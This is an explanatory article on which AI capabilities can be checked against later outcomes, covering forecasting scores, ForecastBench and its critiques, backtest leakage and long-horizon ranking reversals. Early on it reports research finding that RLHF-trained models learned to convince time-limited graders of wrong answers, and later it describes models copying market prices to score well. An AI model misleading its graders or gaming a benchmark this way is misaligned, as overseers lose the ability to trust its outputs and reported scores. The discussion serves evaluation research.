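# Which AI capabilities cannot be validated by waiting for outcomes

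## What it takes to check a capability against later outcomes

Prospective resolution tests judgement by having a person or an AI system commit to a prediction or a choice before the outcome is known, then scoring it against what happens. The US Weather Bureau was scoring rain forecasts this way by 1950. Forecasting tournaments have since done the same for elections, wars and epidemics, and researchers now apply the method to large language models. It suits questions that can be answered soon and clearly, but much of what people want to know about an AI system, such as whether it picks good research projects or gives sound strategic advice, can't be answered that way.

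Testers turn to outcomes because graders' approval becomes weak evidence once an AI system may be better than they are. A grader who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one will approve both, and training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or an automated substitute for them, would rate highly. Graders had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program, and the researchers knew the correct answers. Across three set-ups, RLHF raised approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely raised correctness. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small and the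 graders had little time, so the size of the effect may differ for 2026 systems.

People can still misjudge AI answers, however. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI answers to problems about digital logic circuits, and on seven questions 68% of their judgements marked a wrong answer as right. The students had to say which model was right when none was, which may have raised the figure. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated AI advisers as more persuasive and reliable than human ones, but arguing for the truth helped most clearly among the human advisers. The difficulty is worst on what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. They include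 choosing between research directions among these tasks.

An outcome is better evidence than a judge's grade because whoever settles the question has later evidence that the predictor lacked. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Future-as-Label*, where they train a model on news events. They say that a judge who grades an answer before the outcome is known rereads the same material and may share the predictor's mistakes. An anchor is evidence about an AI system's performance that does not depend on a grader's opinion of its answer.

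### Predict, wait, score

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, asked several models in the autumn of 2025 whether officially reported measles cases in the United States would reach 2,000 that year. For a question like this, the tester first sets the resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as each outcome. Here they specify the source (the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), the threshold and the deadline of 31 December. The model then states a probability, and the tester stores it with its date so that nobody can revise it. After that, the tester waits out the horizon, the time between prediction and outcome, which is about ten weeks in this case. At the end, somebody looks up the count and calculates the score.

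The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A forecast of 0.7 from the model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the count reached 2,000 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fell short. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time.

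Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they claim certainty. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score with this property because weather forecasters had learned to game the older scoring systems. He worked through an example of ten rain forecasts in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for someone who says 30% every time. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.

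Resolving a question still takes some judgement. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had resolved automatically, and found that the AI resolver had made four errors and that three questions needed annulling because the data they relied on did not exist. Questions about obscure events that did not happen were especially difficult, because finding no record of an event is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Still, reading a public record is much easier than judging a forecast on its merits, and a grader can do it without being as good as the forecaster being graded.

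### What a capability needs

A capability can be checked against later outcomes only if those outcomes are observable and arrive soon enough to be useful. The tester must be able to attribute them to the AI system's output, and people must agree beforehand on what counts as success. There must also be many instances, with outcomes that are largely independent of one another.

Measles counts easily meet all of these conditions. Attribution is simple for a pure forecast because the forecast does not affect the number of cases, so the tester only needs to compare the two. When the output is advice, a design or a decision, it is one of several causes of what happens next, and attribution is often the hardest condition to meet.

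Research taste, the skill of judging which untested ideas deserve pursuit, is hard to check against later outcomes. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two projects to a laboratory, which spends a year on it and gets a modest result. Nobody ran the other project, so nobody knows whether it would have done better, and the modest result may come from poor execution of a good idea. A field can also take decades to settle whether an idea was right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relies on agreement with experienced researchers instead of outcomes because proposals in AI safety often concern risks from systems that do not exist yet.

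If a government follows strategic advice to make masks compulsory in an epidemic and deaths then rise, the advice may have been bad, or the government may have acted because deaths were already climbing. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show that even a carefully worded pair of forecasts, one with the mandate and one without it, does not isolate the mandate's effect. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose one when things are going badly.

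Code maintainability means how easily and safely people can later correct, extend or adapt a program. Suppose a team accepts an AI system's code because it passes the tests, and two years later a developer loses a week trying to change it. That outcome comes late and depends on which change the team needed and who made it. Another team might also measure it differently, counting new bugs and ignoring the hours. Approval at the time of acceptance is also a poor guide to maintainability. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made programs less readable even though the programs still passed the graders' own tests.

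For long-run consequences, Karger and colleagues give the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The criterion is very clear, but none of today's forecasters will be alive to learn the answer, and there will be only one outcome to check forecasts against.

Human experts also need feedback. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. When outcomes are too few or too late to score an AI system, they have usually also been too few or too late for its graders to learn from, so expert approval is weakest where testers most need a substitute for outcomes.

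### Slow outcomes and outcomes that never come

The pandemic's toll will take time to become known, but anyone who has the stored forecasts could then score them. The developer's lost week is also slow to show up, or at least hard to find out about early. The project that the laboratory turned down will never have a result.

Earlier decisions often determine which outcomes are on record, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, no one learns what that defendant would have done if released. The records show what happens after release only for the defendants the judge chose to release, and a model that looks accurate on them may do badly on the rest. Without further assumptions, no number of records can establish what would have happened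 to a particular person under a different decision. If a lottery decides who gets an option, the difference between the groups estimates the option's average effect, but what would have happened to each person otherwise is still unknown.

When testers can't use a lottery, they tend to fall back on opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), on predicting neurological recovery, uses ordinary scoring for patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened for the rest. Karger and colleagues propose a more elaborate method called reciprocal scoring, in which two separate groups of accurate forecasters answer an unresolvable question and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. On questions that did resolve, people scored this way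 were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes themselves. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from resolvable questions, and where no outcome exists, two groups that shared a mistake would reward each other for it.

Instead of waiting for slow outcomes, researchers can run a backtest, which asks a model about past events as if they had not yet happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, regard live prediction as the gold standard and explain that researchers resort to backtests because live evaluation can take months or years. Backtests leak answers, sometimes through logic alone. If a model knows it is being tested in 2025, it can deduce that the answer to a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 is no, because a "yes" could not have resolved before 2026. A fair backtest is also limited to events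 from after the model's training data end. For a recent model that period is only months, and a ten-year backtest would need a model that had learned nothing from the past ten years.

### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two options, so that guessing succeeds half the time. How many resolved pairs does it take to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from a guesser? The standard formula, as in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, is

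N ≥ [ (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

where *p*₀ is the guesser's accuracy and *p*₁ the model's. The 1.96 holds the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.5 and 0.6 the top line comes to 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 193.9, so the tester needs 194 independent pairs. (An optional correction in the handbook would add ten.) The number depends steeply on how good the model is:

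| Model's true accuracy | Pairs needed | Years, at ten resolved pairs a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 783 | 78 |
| 60% | 194 | 19 |
| 70% | 47 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 |

Checking against outcomes would therefore reveal an exceptional talent fairly quickly, but detecting a modest yet valuable edge would take 39 years, the time needed to collect 194 pairs at five outcomes a year.

Models do not last that long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired the 5 August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after that date. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5, about sixteen months after its version date. Collecting 194 outcomes in a year means nearly four a week. A tester can still score stored predictions after a model is retired, but the result describes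 a system that customers can no longer use, and applying it to the successor requires a further assumption.

It is harder to collect independent questions than to collect many questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering a set of questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes a winner has about an even chance of scoring very well on the whole set, so a hundred such questions provide far less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. They found few near-duplicates when they checked, but a single ceasefire can settle differently worded questions about hostages and aid lorries together.

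Checking probabilities also takes more data than right-or-wrong choices might suggest, because one event is little evidence of whether 70% was a better estimate than 60%. Even with 1,499 questions, the 95% intervals around the two best models' Brier scores (0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5) overlapped slightly. Gemini still came out ahead whenever the researchers resampled the questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance across many questions, to reduce the role of luck.

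### Two kinds of transfer

A tester who cannot score a capability directly can score something related and argue that the result also applies to the capability. Two quite different arguments fit this description.

Skill transfer is the claim that a forecaster who does well on short-horizon questions also does well on long-horizon or unresolvable ones. If this is true, a model with a good record on ten-week questions about disease would deserve some trust on questions about disease in 2040. The claim can fail because distant questions require different abilities, or because nobody can predict that far ahead. It can also fail because of selection bias, since the questions that resolve in time to be scored differ from the ones that matter.

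Using a surrogate outcome assumes that an early, measurable result can stand in for a later one that matters more. For example, a team might use the number of bugs in a program's first month to estimate what changes will cost in its third year. Predicting the early result accurately doesn't show that this assumption is true. A model could predict first-month bugs perfectly even if they were unrelated to later costs. Surrogates have failed in medicine, where some heart drugs improved an early measurement but harmed patients.

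The two claims therefore need different checks. For skill transfer, the tester has to score the same forecasters at short and long horizons and see whether those who do well at short horizons also do well at long ones. For a surrogate, the tester needs past cases with both the early and the late result on record, and has to check whether actions that improved the early result also improved the late one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name both obstacles in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which describes their field as suffering from slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

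Either check uses up some late outcomes, whose scarcity caused the problem in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when AI systems are trained on easy tasks in the hope that they will perform well on hard ones, nobody can directly measure how well the training carries over without a way to score the hard tasks. They suggest, among other things, testing a model on research that people completed after its training data end, so that the answers exist but the model has not seen them. This provides real outcomes only for projects that somebody chose to carry out, not for those that everybody turned down.

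## ForecastBench and the questions that resolve soon

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people and machines predict events, runs a public test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it publishes new questions, collects probabilities from AI systems and scores them as the questions resolve. It also compares the systems with superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute reported that the best systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The evidence for this is good on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but much thinner on slower questions, because few of those have been scored.

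### How the test works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of question. A program writes "dataset questions" by filling in a template from a public data series, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. The series cover armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and facts on Wikipedia. "Market questions" come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or forecast them. Many of these questions are about one-off events, such as elections.

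For each dataset question, the forecaster gives a separate probability at eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. A market question gets a single probability and resolves whenever the site settles it. The first forecasts date from July 2024, so the three-year ones come due in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034. The institute's results from dataset questions so far therefore cover only horizons of a year or less.

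The human baseline also dates from July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters worked for nine days on 200 questions. Each started with 20, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), and the median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, and it was given the crowd's forecast on the market questions. No model without those forecasts did better than 0.136.

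AI systems in 2026 answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, and a score of 0.10 may be excellent on one set and poor on another. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's public code to show how this is done for market questions: the program subtracts the market's own squared error from the forecaster's. On the market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative number means that they beat the market. The program then adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, 0.0769, and converts the result to a "Brier Index":

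Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

This gives the superforecasters 75.6. Perfect foresight would score 100 on the unadjusted version of the scale, and always saying 50% would score 50.

The adjustment is fair if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that the average forecaster does better, relative to the market, on questions where the market is unsure. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' score, though.

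### The July 2026 result

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests the hypothesis that each leading system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. It was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual 0.05 threshold for declaring a difference. However, a high p-value doesn't prove equal accuracy, because testing on too few questions can also produce one.

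Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which scores only dataset questions and typically starts scoring an entry about ten days after it arrives.

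The institute cautioned that the human forecasts were two years old and that the statistical link between them and the new AI forecasts weakens with time. It also noted that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Another limit is how recent the forecasts were. The name of Cassi's entry includes the date 10 May 2026. New entries have to wait 50 days before they join the main board, and an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, exactly 50 days after that date. If the entry's first forecasts date from 10 May, they were 67 days old when the institute published its report on 16 July, and only the 7-day and 30-day horizons, out of eight for dataset questions, had come due.

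The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by early December.

Metaculus runs a separate contest with fresh human forecasts, in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see their answers. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question, roughly the difference between saying 57% and saying 70% about something that then happens. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, or 69.8% against 70%, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual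 bot.

In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The evidence for rough parity with human forecasters therefore doesn't depend on the old ForecastBench baseline. But these contests also use questions that resolve soon. The spring set resolved between January and May, and the cup's questions had to resolve by September.

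### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has published two critiques of ForecastBench. It has a commercial interest in the benchmark's results, but readers can check most of its points.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, argues that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons are overrepresented among them. The overall score gives dataset and market questions equal weight so that the more numerous dataset questions don't dominate it. This also makes the human baseline depend heavily on a few questions, because the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

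*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July report, adds that some market questions are really data questions. It cites two of the institute's examples: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Many market questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that half had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

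Another complaint is that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while clients usually want a range of values or a choice among several outcomes. The institute has announced that in autumn 2026 it will add "quantile questions", which ask for a range of values. On Metaculus, 44% of the spring questions were already numeric or multiple choice, and the close result there suggests that parity doesn't depend on the yes-or-no format.

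A more serious worry is that a model can get a decent score by copying market prices instead of forecasting. The institute had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that systems on the main board have tools, so the market price is the right standard for them. An entry that only copied the price in its prompt would score 70.9 on the index. Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions, so copying that price can't explain its rank.

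The price seems to matter a great deal for most other entries. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did worse than the price in their prompts, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's own models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, the latter close to the score for always forecasting 50%. Much of the measured skill therefore comes from the human crowd that set the price.

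Good Judgment's complaint about the human baseline is partly right. The forecasts are old, as the Forecasting Research Institute itself says, and the superforecasters could not keep updating them. However, they did not work entirely alone, since they had a group stage. On the other hand, a reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that comparing one model with a group's median favours the humans, because the median usually beats the group's individual members.

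The institute doesn't seem to have answered Good Judgment point by point. Its planned changes would address the old baseline and the yes-or-no format, but they would not make slow questions resolve faster.

### Which questions get written

Selection bias starts before anyone makes a forecast. A table reproduced by Paleka and colleagues breaks down ForecastBench's 6,402 questions by topic. Of these, 3,353 (52%) concern security and defence, and all but 133 of those come from a single database of conflicts and protests. Another 259 concern science and technology. More than half of the questions from Polymarket are about sport.

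The test itself is less imbalanced than the table makes it look. Karger and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from each of the nine sources and spread them across topics, so the conflict database supplied about a ninth of the questions in each round. But sampling can't add kinds of question that nobody wrote. The dataset questions follow a few templates about whether a number will go up or down. The market questions are ones people wanted to bet on, and the institute prefers those with plenty of trading.

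The mix of topics affects a model's score. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models, without access to search, 25 questions on each of six topics. Accuracy was 84% to 88% on geopolitics and 40% to 56% on finance. These figures are rough because there were so few questions per topic, but every model did much better on geopolitics than on finance.

Automated question generation can broaden the topics, and Bosse and colleagues built their system partly for that purpose. AI agents turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 questions. The system kept a question only if other agents rated it "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and the agent checking whether it could be resolved answered "very certainly yes". After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions (11%) remained. The instructions also required every question to resolve within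 about three months.

These rules make sense for a test, because a vague question produces a meaningless score, but they exclude some subjects almost completely. One question that met the rules asked whether the European Union would publish a regulation by 31 December 2025 requiring a minimum share of recycled plastic in new vehicles. A minister would want advice on whether such a regulation is a good idea, but that question would have failed on both clarity and timing. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the news favours current affairs over science and technology.

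Contests with human-written questions apply the same filter. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks for questions that will have an objective answer by the end of 2027. It favors asking whether a particular NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record over asking whether the year will be "especially hot".

### Which questions have resolved by scoring day

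Even a well-chosen set of questions can mislead if somebody scores it early. Take 100 independent questions, each asking whether some event will happen within ten years. Suppose that each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year in which it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it happens at some point in the ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so about 40 questions will end as "yes" and 60 as "no".

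After one year, about five of the events have happened, and those questions have resolved "yes". The other 95 are still open, because nobody can record a "no" until the ten years are up. If a tester scores the resolved questions then, a forecaster who correctly said 40% every time gets a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An alarmist who said 99% every time gets 0.0001.

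After five years, about 23 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". The 60 questions whose answer is "no" all resolve at the end of the tenth year. The correct forecaster's average is then 0.24 and the alarmist's is 0.59. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 would not help, because the early sample would be just as skewed toward "yes".

ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid this problem within each horizon because they resolve on a fixed date whatever the answer is, but the problem remains for its market questions. Of the 90 in the superforecasters' set, 57 had resolved two years later. The comparison with AI leaves out the other 33, and nobody knows yet how either side would have done on them.

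Karger and colleagues originally scored each unresolved market question against the site's latest crowd forecast. This keeps slow questions in the score, but it replaces the outcome with other people's opinion. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a system that looks up the current market price then gets a nearly perfect score. For backtests, they recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by scoring day. That rule removes the bias in the answers but leaves out all slow questions. In the example, it would exclude all 100 questions until the ten years had passed.

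### How early scoring can reverse a ranking

Scoring only fast questions can also put the wrong system on top. Suppose that 30% of the questions that matter resolve quickly and 70% slowly, and that two systems have these accuracies:

| | Fast questions (30%) | Slow questions (70%) | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 85% | 60% | 67.5% |
| System B | 80% | 70% | 73% |

System A scores 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 60 = 67.5 overall, and system B scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73. A tester who sees only the fast questions picks A, the worse system. A leads by five points on fast questions and trails by ten on slow ones, so picking A would be right only if more than two-thirds of the questions that matter were fast.

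The example assumes that the systems have different strengths. If B were better at both kinds of question, scores on the fast ones would correctly rank it first. Models do sometimes have different strengths, at least between types of question. In the 2024 results from Karger and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.069 on market questions and 0.186 on dataset questions when both models had the crowd's forecasts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.106 and 0.162. GPT-4o came out ahead overall because the two types had equal weight. Gemini would have won if dataset questions had made up more than about 61% of the score.

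Those figures compare types of question, so they don't show that rankings change with the horizon.

### Backtests and their leaks

Backtests avoid the wait but bring back the early-scoring problem, because their questions have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set gave away their answers in the same way as the question about Queen Elizabeth. For example, the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could only have resolved early as "yes".

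Writing questions from old news articles creates a different leak. One such question was whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The questions in that set contained enough clues that even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no ones correctly.

The model may also have seen the answer. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 without search, and it got 69.2% of past questions right. When they removed questions that had opened before its training data ended, accuracy dropped to 52.7%. The remaining questions may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Search tools can also reveal answers. Karkar and Chopra set a date limit on news searches and still had to delete articles from after that date. A fixed archive of old articles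 is safer, but *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that it limits an AI system to what the archive's creators collected.

These problems can be large enough to overturn a result. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The model was ahead only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

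### Is forecasting a fair test of general judgement?

Forecasting has advantages as a test. Metaculus (2026) argues that nobody can leak answers that don't exist yet, and that testers can keep making the questions harder as models improve. The questions also cover many subjects, so a forecaster has to find evidence, weigh it and decide how confident to be. But a contestant can gamble on one big event that settles many questions, and models can copy market prices, so "ungameable" is too strong a word when Bosse and colleagues call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence".

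Some evidence supports the broader claim. Karger and colleagues found that models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, also had better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.68, negative because lower Brier scores are better). Bosse and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. In Metaculus's spring contest, all eight models run at both standard and higher reasoning levels did better at the higher level. Even in the artificial world of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), model rankings correlated at 0.48 with an index of general capability.

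Forecasting scores therefore reflect general ability to some extent, but scores on almost any difficult test would too, and Chatbot Arena scores explained less than half of the variation in Brier scores. None of these findings compares a model's forecasts with its success at choosing research projects or advising a business.

Some of human forecasters' skill does carry over to longer horizons. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. This supports skill transfer over most of a year on tournament questions.

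Results on other kinds of question are less encouraging. Advice usually depends on conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. In 2024 models had also struggled to give probabilities for combinations of two events. The best model scored 0.130 (lower is better), while multiplying the superforecasters' separate forecasts for the two events, as if they were independent, would have scored 0.076.

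Good forecasters, human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Astral Codex Ten reports misses in the same direction every year, and suggests that the usual method of starting from past frequencies may work badly in a field that changes this fast. The same method scores well on most questions that resolve within a few months.

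## ForecastBench-Sim: do model rankings hold at longer horizons?

The AI systems that forecast best over a few weeks may not be the best over several years. ForecastBench can't settle this yet, because none of its three-year questions has come due. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to shorten the wait by asking models about the future of a computer game. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to do better at every horizon. On questions that asked for a range of values, they did better than less capable models at short horizons but worse at long ones. The same reversal appears in tests on old measles records, although it depends partly on the scoring rule and on whether the models know what the numbers represent.

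### Playing the game on

*ForecastBench-Sim* uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies, collect gold and fight one another. Computer-controlled players start a game, and the researchers freeze it at turn 60. They produce a report of about 300 lines, with tables showing how each civilisation's cities, gold, territory and population have changed, a list of events and a few maps. A language model reads the report and answers questions about seven later points, every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers check its answers against what happens in the rest of the game. Since each game is new, no model can have read about it beforehand.

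In one game, a civilisation called Komi had 19 cities at turn 60. One yes-or-no question is whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. A matching question is how many it will have, and the model answers with its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should fall below the 90th percentile nine times in ten.

The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, all from just 11 games. The researchers also asked about the state of the game at turn 60, which the report gives directly. Nine models they examined closely answered almost perfectly, so misreading the report doesn't explain the later errors. Their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270, the longest horizon. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

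### Scoring a range of values

For numerical questions, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats one numerical question as a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold: will the civilisation have at most 100 gold, at most 101, and so on? At each threshold it takes the squared error of the forecast probability, as the Brier score does, and then it adds up the errors:

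CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *y* is the outcome and *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *z* or less. The term 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 if the outcome was *z* or less, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

Suppose two forecasters each see an 80% chance that a civilisation will have 300 gold at turn 240. Forecaster A puts the other 20% on 400 gold, and forecaster B puts it on 3,000. The civilisation ends up with 300. On the question of whether it would have more than 350, both forecast 20% and get a Brier score of 0.04. But A's CRPS is 0.2² × 100 = 4, because A was off by 0.2 at every threshold between 300 and 400. B was off by 0.2 at every threshold between 300 and 3,000, which gives a CRPS of 0.2² × 2,700 = 108.

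If the civilisation had ended up with 3,000 gold instead, B would have scored better, with 1,728 against A's 2,664. The CRPS therefore doesn't always favour low forecasts, but it heavily penalises a very high upper estimate when growth stops.

### The reversal

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared the forecast quality of 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, with their general capability. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that ranking the models by capability and by forecast quality gave the same order, and −1 would mean that the two orders were reversed.

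On numerical questions, the correlation was +0.67 at turn 90 and −0.42 at turn 270. The yes-or-no results in *ForecastBench-Sim*, from a slightly different set of about 30 models, show no such change of sign:

| Turn | Capability and numerical forecasts | Capability and yes-or-no forecasts | Real ForecastBench scores and yes-or-no forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | +0.67 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
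| 210 | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| 240 | −0.32 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| 270 | −0.42 | +0.56 | +0.48 |

The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so it only just excludes zero. Merrill and colleagues calculated it by resampling the models but not the 11 games, so it doesn't reflect how much the correlation might change with a different set of games. But the correlation stayed negative when they left out each AI company in turn, and it strengthened to −0.68 when they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 releases.

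The reversal appeared only for quantities that often fall. Gold, territory, population and number of cities all had negative correlations at turn 270. The correlations were positive for the overall score and for the number of technologies, which the rules don't allow to fall. Gold contributed most to the reversal and was the only quantity with an individually statistically significant correlation. It dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. Without gold, the correlation for the quantities that often fall was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

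### Growth that breaks

Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to the 90th-percentile estimate. When they scored this estimate on its own, the correlation between its score and model capability fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. They explain this by suggesting that more capable models detect growth more accurately and extrapolate it further. These models raise their upper estimates to follow the trend but leave their lower estimates unchanged. If a war or a collapse then ends the growth, the upper estimate is far too high.

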